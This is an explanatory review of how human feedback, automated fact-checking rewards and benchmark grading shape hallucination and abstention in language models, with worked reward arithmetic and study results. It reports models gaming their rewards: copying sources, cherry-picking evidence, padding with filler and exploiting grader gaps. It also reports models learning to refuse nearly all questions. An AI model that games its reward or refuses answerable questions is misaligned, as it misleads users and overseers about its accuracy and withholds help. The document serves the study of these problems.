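A simple calculation shows how feedback can make guessing worthwhile. It is an illustration, not a model of any company's training. Score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error that the labeller detects −c. An error that goes undetected looks right, so it also scores 1. If the labeller detects errors with probability d, and the model has a chance p of being right, the expected score of answering is

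p + (1 − p) × [ (1 − d) − dc ] = 1 − (1 − p) × d(1 + c)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means when

p > 1 − 1 / ( d(1 + c) )

If d(1 + c) is at most 1, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If c = 1 and the labeller catches every error (d = 1), the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.375 at d = 0.8 and to zero at d = 0.5.

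The estimates of d from Hosking and colleagues' experiment give a sense of scale.

| Wording of the answer | Detection rate d | Penalty c above which abstaining ever pays | Penalty c for a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 57% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| No instruction | 21% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Assertive | 9% | 10.1 | 21.2 |

If labellers catch only 9% of errors, they would have to penalise each caught error 21 times as much as they reward a right answer, just to stop the model from answering when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

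The table also shows how guessing and sounding sure reinforce each other, because a model's wording affects d. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and c = 1, a cautious guess scores 0.20 on average, an assertive guess scores 0.87, and abstaining scores 0. Training on such scores would favour the assertive guess, even though nobody asked for overconfidence.

Real labellers may also penalise abstention. If "I don't know" loses *a* points, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 + *a*)/(*d*(1 + *c*)). With perfect detection (*d* = 1) and *c* = 1, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Instructing labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty makes *a* negative and raises the threshold, which fits the hedging that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT. The calculation leaves out partial credit, long answers with many claims, and the fact that preference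 data record comparisons instead of points.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute the incentive to guess more to benchmarks than to labellers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This corresponds to c = 0 and d = 1 in the formula above, so there is no threshold and a guess never scores worse than a blank. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it is unsure. They compare this with students bluffing in exams, but note that students also learn outside school how much harm a confident mistake can do.

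They looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still score "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content. Language models grade several of the ten and may accept wrong answers, which puts d below 1 and makes guessing even more attractive.

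"Why Language Models Hallucinate" credits RLHF and DPO with reducing some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That agrees with GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA. When a model has learned both a popular falsehood and the truth, feedback can teach it to prefer the truth. But if the model never learned an obscure person's birthday, feedback that favors true answers can't supply the date, and the model can improve only by declining to answer.

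The researchers propose stating a confidence target t in each question, with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. A mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With perfect grading, this penalty makes t exactly the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used such penalties. Without a stated target, developers would have to guess how much caution the test rewards, and no single model could be best for every penalty. Kalai and colleagues want these rules in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

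One objection is that many false answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a familiar misconception and could therefore be both wrong and confident. A penalty for mistakes does not stop a model from giving a false answer to which it assigns a 95% probability. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors have other causes, such as false training data and models too weak for the task, and apply the grading argument only to answers given under uncertainty. The share of hallucinations that such answers make up has to be measured, but models' large calibration errors on TruthfulQA suggest that the rest is not negligible.

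The proposal also requires a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose post-training has left a model 95% confident on questions where it is right 70% of the time. If told to answer only when more than 90% confident, it would answer them all and score an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points per question. The test would at least reveal this overconfidence, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. An examiner could compare accuracy and errors at several confidence targets to see whether the model changes its behaviour as it should, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

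A model might also decline more often without following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on open models and stated scoring rules, makes that distinction in its title. Any mention of penalties could trigger refusals, much as permission to say "no comment" led the InstructGPT paper's SFT model to give truthful but uninformative answers 65% of the time. Besides counting refusals, evaluators therefore have to check that the model declines the questions it would have got wrong, and that it declines more of them when t goes up.

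The weakest step in the argument is the one from tests to training. Benchmark scores affect a model only indirectly, when developers use them to choose among training methods and versions. Kalai and colleagues support this step with a survey of tests and a proof about the best response to them, but they don't test it by changing the grading and retraining a model. Kang and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because their model learned to guess or abstain depending on how the reward scored abstention. It shows that a model will respond to such an incentive during training, but it doesn't measure how strongly public leaderboards influence the rewards that companies use.

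## Human feedback from labellers who check facts

Preference training amplifies a slight preference for true answers as strongly as a slight preference for false ones, so its effect on hallucination depends heavily on how many errors labellers catch. Several research groups tried to help labellers catch more errors by showing them the source text or asking them to judge individual claims. Some of the resulting models were also given a search engine or new example answers, so isolating the effect of the feedback requires comparing each model with a version that had the same sources and examples but no preference training.

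### Summarisers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four summaries and were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy. The researchers themselves then checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it.

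| Model | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model trained only on feedback was so accurate because it mostly copied whole sentences, 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit posts. The model that started from supervised training copied much less (30% and 6%) and often paraphrased badly, for example by swapping names. Adding feedback to the supervised model increased the number of accurate summaries by three in one test and one in the other, which could easily be chance.

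Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate and GPT-2 already copied some of the time, so training reinforced it. The other is that labellers could work faster by checking mainly whether a summary was copied. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, which suggests that they gave little weight to anything except easily checked accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) that the labellers' preferences did not always match its own.

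The researchers were slow to notice the problem because labels arrived while the model was training, which made quality control harder. When they made the same choices on Reddit summaries themselves, they agreed with the labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks from four. In its next summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI had people compare two summaries at a time instead of choosing from four.

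### Answers that come with evidence

Copying works when the user supplies the text, but for an open question someone has to find a source first. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model do this. GPT-3 used a text-only web browser to search, open pages and quote passages, then wrote an answer from those passages. They trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

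Labellers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, with the quoted passages in view. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, compared the answers on several qualities and finally gave an overall verdict, in which unsupported information was supposed to matter most. They did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge.

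However, much of this care may not have affected the model. For most of the project, labellers had to follow the full procedure for only one comparison in ten, and the reward model learned only from their overall verdicts.

The right baseline for WebGPT's PPO model is the version trained only on demonstrations, because it has the same browser and the same examples. Labellers preferred the PPO model's answers to the baseline's 58% of the time. The figure was 68% for a simpler use of the feedback, in which the baseline model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one.

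Both figures measure overall preference, so they don't show how much the feedback reduced fabrication. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labellers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, the best version of WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and did better than GPT-3. But GPT-3 had neither the browser nor the demonstrations, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either.

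DeepMind's GopherCite made the evidence quicker to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to give a short answer followed by a quotation from a page that Google Search had found. In one answer about Scooby-Doo, it wrote "A Great Dane dog" and quoted a sentence that names the breed. The software allowed only exact quotations, so the model could not invent a passage, though it could still choose a misleading one.

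GopherCite's raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose their preferred answer. GopherCite's reward model, unlike WebGPT's, was trained on the judgements of plausibility and support as well as the preferences.

Human checking also shaped GopherCite before any reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Gopher on its own answers, keeping only those that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. Comparing the SFT model with the final one would therefore miss part of the effect of checking.

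Raters found answers from the finished GopherCite system both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions from ELI5. When the system withheld its answers to the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

Out of 100 factual questions, that means about 60 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20. By declining to answer some questions, GopherCite lost about 20 good answers and avoided 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. The trade was better on ELI5, where it lost about 13 good answers and avoided 20 bad ones. These results show that a reward model trained on checked answers can help a system decide when not to answer. They don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect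 of retrieval, since the system used both.

### Supported but false

A cited passage can be wrong. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and answered that "the power of thought" can make a wish come true. GopherCite had no filter for untrustworthy pages, and Menick and colleagues found that it could choose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They conclude from its TruthfulQA results that not every claim with supporting evidence is true.

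Training can make this worse, because the reward depends on whether labellers find the evidence convincing. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick evidence. If one page in twenty repeats a myth, a model that reads a single page will find support for the myth 5% of the time, but one that can choose among 64 independently drawn pages will find it 96% of the time. The labeller sees only the page the model quotes and cannot tell how many others contradicted it.

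The two projects also gave labellers different instructions about using their own knowledge. WebGPT's labellers could count common knowledge as support, which could lead them to accept a popular misconception. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but this helps only when the rater knows the subject.

Citations can also influence readers who don't check them. Nakano and colleagues note that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and might lead people to rely on them too much. They suggest debate as one remedy. Models would look for evidence both for and against a claim, so that the labeller sees both sides.

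### Marking the false sentence

When labellers compare whole answers, the reward model's training data doesn't show which sentence was wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether marking individual errors helps. The experiment also comes closest to isolating the effect of feedback from labellers who have the source.

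They used questions with more than one reasonable interpretation and gave the model Wikipedia passages containing the information it needed. Every version therefore had the same material, with no search involved. They first used SFT to train T5-large, a language model from Google, on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then read the SFT model's answers to the remaining training questions alongside the passages and a human-written reference answer. They marked three types of error:

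- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, in parts of sentences;
- facts that were incorrect or that the passages did not support, in sentences;
- missing information, in the answer as a whole.

For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences between pairs of answers. They had the same passages and were told to consider every error they could find, but did not have to mark any.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During PPO, the reward for the token a_t at position t was

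r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) w_k R_k(x, y, j) − β log( P(a_t | s_t) / P_SFT(a_t | s_t) )

Here k is the type of error, j is a segment of the answer y to prompt x, and T_jk is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each segment gets its reward as soon as it ends. R_k is the reward model's score, w_k is its weight, and s_t is the text so far. The last term is the usual KL penalty. For relevance and factuality, R_k is +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one.

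The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A short, relevant sentence therefore earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points if the factuality model accepts it and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it doesn't.

The human evaluation covered 200 test questions. Preference RLHF greatly reduced factual errors compared with the SFT model, but it increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Fine-grained RLHF reduced factual errors further, without the increase in irrelevant text. Automatic scores from the reward models followed the same pattern:

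| Training | Sentences with no factual error found | Parts of sentences with no relevance error found | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| SFT on all 3,853 answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| SFT on 1,000, then preference RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| SFT on 1,000, then fine-grained RLHF | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

Comparing the first and third rows shows the effect of ordinary preference feedback. The second row shows that more demonstrations alone would not have given the same gain. The scores somewhat favour fine-grained RLHF, in the last row, because it was trained with the reward models that produced the scores, but the human evaluation is consistent with them.

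This result differs from those of the studies in which standard preference training increased hallucination. The labellers' access to the passages is a likely reason, but Wu and colleagues did not test this by running a version in which labellers worked without them. The factual error rate also leaves out any false claims in text that workers had already marked as irrelevant, and preference RLHF produced more of that text.

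Fine-grained RLHF improved factuality, but workers did not clearly prefer its answers overall. When they compared whole answers to 200 questions, they rated fine-grained RLHF better than preference RLHF on 61 (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest, and chance could explain that difference.

### How the rewards pull against each other

Marking errors does not remove the incentive to guess. If p is the probability that the factuality model accepts a short, relevant sentence, writing it adds 0.3 + 0.5(2p − 1) = p − 0.2 points to the reward on average, leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty. Guessing therefore raises the average reward whenever p is above 20%. But copying a sentence from the passages usually adds more than guessing, because the factuality model is much more likely to accept it.

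The trained models did copy from the passages. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became longer and the share of sentences with no factual error found rose from 76% to 86%. The extra text came largely from the passages, so the longer answers were more accurate, though they also contained more irrelevant material. In FLAME, by contrast, longer biographies contained more false claims.

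Removing one reward at a time shows what each contributes. Without the relevance reward, answers on the development set grew to nearly twice the length of the SFT model's and copied heavily. Without the factuality reward, the model answered more directly but hallucinated more. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank off Italy, it answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. With all three rewards, the model correctly stated what the $2 billion covered but still did not give the cost of raising the ship.

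Labellers found specific questions easier than overall comparisons. Two labellers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. About a third of the labelled sentences contained one, so labellers who marked sentences at random at that rate would agree about 56% of the time. The preference reward model predicted labellers' choices with 57.2% accuracy, yet training on it reduced factual errors.

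### More accurate reward models, worse answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produced more factual language models than the most accurate ones did. Using Wu's data, they trained reward models for different lengths of time, so that accuracy on factual errors ranged from 64% to 77%, and used them to train three sizes of T5. Moderately accurate reward models also gave the best results for relevance and completeness.

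Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones gave more useful rewards and kept training stable. Another possibility is that accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to predict how well a reward model will work in PPO. Wu's labels are for the SFT model's answers, and a reward model that scores those accurately may still be wrong about the different answers produced later in training.

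The evidence for the paradox is limited. Other reward models, not people, graded the results, and the factuality grader was right only 77.8% of the time. Accuracy can also be misleading when most sentences are correct. About 68% of the sentences in Wu's training data had no factual error, so on similar data a reward model that approved everything would fall within the range of accuracies tested. And because the comparison had many moderately accurate models but only one most accurate model, noise alone could often make a moderately accurate one score best. The result is a good reason to check the trained model's answers instead of relying on the reward model's accuracy, but it does little to support preferring less accurate labels.

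### The cost of checking

A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes on average, whereas Hosking and colleagues' pay rates implied that an overall judgement of two answers took less than a minute and a half. At 10 minutes each, WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons come to about 3,600 hours.

In Wu's experiment, marking errors and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes per question and cost about $1.65, while writing a full answer takes an estimated 15 minutes. At that rate, the human-written answers behind the second row of the table took about 960 hours. Writing the 1,000 answers and giving feedback on the other 2,853 questions took about 535 hours and produced a more factual model. But the workers started with the relevant passages and a reference answer, which few labellers would have for an ordinary chatbot conversation. Wu and colleagues think the reference answer is unnecessary in practice,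 though they did not measure how long the work takes without it.

All three projects also chose their labellers carefully. WebGPT's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree and went through a paid trial. GopherCite's training data came only from raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a test set, and Wu and colleagues selected 15 workers from about 70 applications. Even so, WebGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (with half credit when one of them called a tie). The results may not carry over to anonymous users who vote on answers for free.

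Labellers need less expertise when they have the source in front of them, because judging whether a passage supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. But they still need some knowledge to see that a passage about a disaster's total cost doesn't give the cost of raising a ship. Such distinctions would be harder to make in a medical or legal passage.

### GPT-4 in place of the labeller

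Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, avoided this cost by using GPT-4 to find the errors. (This is not the Li who led *More RLHF, More Trust?*) They call the method RLHF, but no person compared the answers. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in a model's answer and rewrote the answer, repeating this up to five times until it found none. The original and corrected answers formed a preference pair. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores to train two chat models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, with PPO.

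The two answers in a pair differed mainly in their errors, so the feedback targeted hallucination much more directly than ordinary preferences do. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions from five domains. The table shows the average share of false statements in an answer. The last column is for the original Vicuna with two web search results added to its prompt and no further training.

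| Domain | Alpaca, before and after RLHF | Vicuna, before and after RLHF | Vicuna with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 30.9%, 28.3% | 27.8%, 25.9% | 13.8% |
| Finance | 29.0%, 28.7% | 25.3%, 23.9% | 21.5% |
| Science | 13.2%, 13.8% | 13.8%, 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Education | 28.9%, 26.3% | 27.6%, 25.4% | 21.5% |
| Open domain | 29.0%, 25.0% | 30.3%, 25.8% | 21.4% |

The share fell in nine of the ten comparisons, most clearly on open-domain questions, which draw on Wikipedia. It hardly changed on science questions. With about 200 questions per domain, differences of a point or less mean little. Li and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of specialist subjects.

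The share of answers with at least one false statement fell in all ten comparisons, by between 1 and 15 percentage points. The trained models wrote shorter answers, which probably accounts for some of the drop. On education questions, for example, the share of Alpaca's answers with an error fell by 19%, but the share of its statements that were false fell by only 9%.

Search results helped Vicuna more than RLHF did in every domain, and in biomedicine they halved its share of false statements. Access to sources alone could therefore explain much of WebGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3.

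GPT-4 also graded the final answers. Its judgements matched human annotations more than 91% of the time in every domain, but that comparison used ChatGPT's answers, not those of the trained models. If GPT-4 misjudged a false claim as true, it would have left the claim in the corrected answer during training and accepted it again when grading. It could also label a statement "unknown", and Li and colleagues counted only statements labelled false as errors. A model could therefore lower its measured error rate by making claims that GPT-4 could not judge.

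## Automated rewards for true claims and for right answers

A program that checks facts can replace the labeller while the rest of the training stays the same. If hallucination then falls, the problem with ordinary preference training was the feedback, not reinforcement learning or DPO themselves. Developers also use a simpler automatic reward, which checks whether a model's final answer to a maths problem or quiz question matches the known solution. Confident wording doesn't affect this reward, but the model gets no credit for sound reasoning or for declining to guess.

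### Preferences from a fact-checker

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models on preferences that no person had supplied. (Tian and Mitchell also led the study of stated confidence.) Their two tasks were short biographies of 355 well-known people and answers to questions about 200 medical conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Llama 1 7B writes ten biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
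2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A fact-checking model compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article, and the answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer, and DPO trains on the pairs.

Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 pairs. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional needs about 9 minutes to check one biography. At that rate, checking the 2,960 training biographies by hand would take about 440 hours.

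A second version of the method does not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If 15 of the 20 replies say that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the score is 0.75. This measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether the claim matches the most common answer. A claim that Ma plays the flute would therefore also score 0.75. The method can still work on average, because a model that consistently gives one answer will usually give the same answer when it writes a biography.

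The results for Llama 2 7B, with average numbers of facts per answer, were:

| Training | True and false facts, biographies | Share true | True and false facts, medical | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2, 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8, 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 17.1, 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence scores | 11.3, 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70.4% |
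| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's RLHF model | 19.0, 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6, 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 19.9, 4.1 | 83.1% | 9.4, 5.3 | 68.2% |

The first two rows show the effect of the preference stage alone. DPO on Wikipedia scores cut false facts by more than half in biographies and by nearly half in medical answers. The number of true facts rose, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. Preference training can reduce fabrication considerably when the preferences favor true claims.

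Tian and colleagues put more emphasis on the comparison with Llama-2-Chat, in which the share of false facts in biographies fell by 58%. That comparison is less controlled, because Meta trained Llama-2-Chat for general conversation on other data, while Tian and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same two tasks. The last row is more relevant to chatbots because it shows that a model can keep most of what it learned from RLHF and still make fewer errors after further training.

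The same kind of automatic checker supplied the preferences and graded the results, so the model could have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. The share of facts they judged correct rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The automatic scores for the same comparison rose from 67% to 92% in biographies and from 53% to 81% in medical answers. The human checks therefore confirmed the improvement, but the automatic scores overstated it for medical answers.

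GPT-4 judged the tuned answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1, and some tuned biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues leave open how best to combine factual rewards with the usual ones. Everyone in their biographies had a Wikipedia page, so the checker always had a source to check claims against.

A fact-checker can also be used to repair existing preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in a public set of comparisons as factual or hallucinated. The method swapped the two answers when the preferred one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. It also gave extra weight in training to pairs in which only one answer was factual.

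Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven instruction-tuned models tested. The repaired version had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. For Qwen2-7B, for instance, the rate was 23.8% after ordinary DPO and 8.2% after the repaired version. Gemma-2-2B's rate still rose slightly with the repaired version, from 9.8% to 11.6%. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, with no human check like the one Tian and colleagues ran.

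### Five methods retrained on one model

Other groups have since reported gains from factual rewards, each with its own models, data and scoring. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five of these methods, not including Tian's:

| Method | Algorithm | What earns reward | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | Share of claims that evidence supports | None |
| FactAlign | KTO | Precision and recall of claims, for whole answers and for sentences | None |
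| KnowRL | GRPO | Correct short answer, true statements in the reasoning, right format | 1 point |
| FactGRPO | Dr. GRPO | Share and number of supported claims, relevance | None |
| FAITH | PPO | Answer that fits an estimate of what the model knows | Yes, if the model lacks the answer |

KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs of answers. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO.

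Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method as its developers had described it. None reproduced in full, although some of the gains held. FLAME's biography precision came out at 54.2%, above the published 47.9%, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with standard DPO, where the original had won 51.2%. The gain in factuality held, then, and the claim that it cost nothing in helpfulness did not. (The original reward models are not public, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes.)

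This rerun also provides independent evidence on ordinary preference training. After standard DPO, the 70-billion-parameter SFT model's precision fell on all three tests, from 53.9% to 51.6% on biographies, from 44.3% to 43.7% on factual instructions and from 54.7% to 51.5% on mixed questions. The drops are small and come from one training run, but they are broadly consistent with the original FLAME experiment, in which precision fell on two of the three tests.

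FactAlign's published model showed the clearest improvement in the study. It made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 for the model it started from, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5, so neither shorter answers nor refusals explain the gain. When Amatya and colleagues used the method to train a smaller model, without the general preference data that the developers mixed in, the combined precision and recall score fell by 2.6 points. An ablation in the original paper also showed no gain without that data.

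Limited resources restricted the FactGRPO replication to about a tenth of the published training. Biography precision rose by 1.1 points, compared with the developers' reported rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims fell. This result is weak evidence of what the full training would do. In the FAITH replication, the average gain was 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the matching version of the original.

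They then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way. The table shows results for 490 biographies, which VeriScore checked by web search, and for 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The figures for unsupported claims and wrong answers were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | Precision | SimpleQA, declined | SimpleQA, wrong |
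|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% | 85.1% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 18.5 | 28.1% | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

Every method reduced the number of true claims per biography. FLAME removed more unsupported claims than supported ones, but its average precision did not improve. KnowRL wrote more and became significantly less precise. FAITH had the best precision because its supervised stage, which used short quiz answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. On SimpleQA, the same model never declined to answer and was nearly always wrong.

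Apart from FAITH's misleading figure, the only statistically significant improvement was in FactGRPO's combined precision and recall score on biographies, which was 0.017 higher than the starting model's after Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims. No method improved significantly on factual instructions. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Methods that train on fresh answers did no better than those that use stored ones, and the preference or reinforcement learning stage changed long-answer precision by less than three points in every case.

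Different starting models may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with Tian's. Tian and colleagues' largest gains came from models fine-tuned only with supervised training on one narrow task. When they started from Llama-2-Chat instead of the Llama 2 SFT model, the share of true facts rose less than half as much on both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, like Llama-2-Chat, had already gone through Meta's full post-training, and it declined to answer four-fifths of the SimpleQA questions, so it may also have had less to gain from training that rewarded true answers.

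Some of the training may also have been too weak to test the rewards. Amatya and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and ran each method once. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. When they scored every model's answers with FLAME's reward, the starting model scored higher than the model trained with FLAME. If training doesn't raise its own reward, the result can't show whether a higher reward would have meant fewer falsehoods.

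### What a claim counter pays for

Even a reward that checks every claim can encourage guessing. With S supported claims out of T in total, the main part of FactGRPO's reward is

S / (1 + T)

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.73, and one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, so a longer answer gets a higher reward at the same precision. If the model adds one claim with a chance p of being supported to an answer with S supported claims out of T, the expected reward becomes (S + p) / (2 + T). This is higher than before whenever p is above S / (1 + T). In a biography with 12 supported claims out of 28, adding any claim with more than a 41% chance of being supported raises the expected reward. In one with 9 out of 10, the chance has to exceed 82%. Adding a guess is therefore most likely to raise the expected reward in answers that are already inaccurate.

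True statements that do not address the prompt also raise the reward. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the amount of filler. A separate term meant to reward relevance contributed little, and training without it gave almost the same results. The reward did nothing to discourage filler, but it did not create the problem, since the starting model also pads its answers.

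The checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates hold generally, a measured precision of 35% corresponds to a true precision of about 57%. A reward based on such a checker would often penalize true claims for which the search found no support, and would probably penalize claims about obscure facts most.

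### Paying for "I don't know"

KnowRL's reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than refusing only when p is above two-thirds.

In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model had learned to refuse between 97% and 100% of questions by the last fifth of training, and its outputs had shrunk from 344 tokens to 89. They avoided this only by combining the supervised stage with the learning rate stated in the KnowRL paper, which is lower than the one in its released code. In that run the model refused 0.2% of questions.

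The run that kept answering had an average reward of about −0.64, which is less than it would have earned by always refusing. A refusal earns 1 point for the answer and loses at most 1 for bad formatting, so it scores at least 0. The run probably kept answering because the supervised stage had made refusals rare, so reinforcement learning had few to reinforce. A training run can therefore look healthy because the model has not learned the behaviour the reward favours.

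KnowRL's published model declined to answer 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the developers' own figures, but the number of correct answers fell from 9 to 2. The number of wrong answers, calculated by subtraction, fell from 440 to 33.

The higher accuracy does not mean that the model knows more. For someone who wants to avoid false answers, losing 7 right answers to prevent 407 wrong ones is an excellent trade. Abstaining this often would be a bad trade on questions that the model can usually answer, but SimpleQA has very few of those for a model this weak. Kang and colleagues' model was similarly sensitive to the score for abstaining.

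### A reward for the final answer alone

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, so a model that is unsure gets more reward on average by guessing.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how this discourages abstention. Suppose the model produces eight answers to a question: one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.33, which gives 2.65 for the lucky guess and −0.38 for each of the others. The update therefore makes the lucky guess more probable and penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess. If all eight answers had received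 zero reward, the model would have learned nothing from the question, because the rewards would not have differed.

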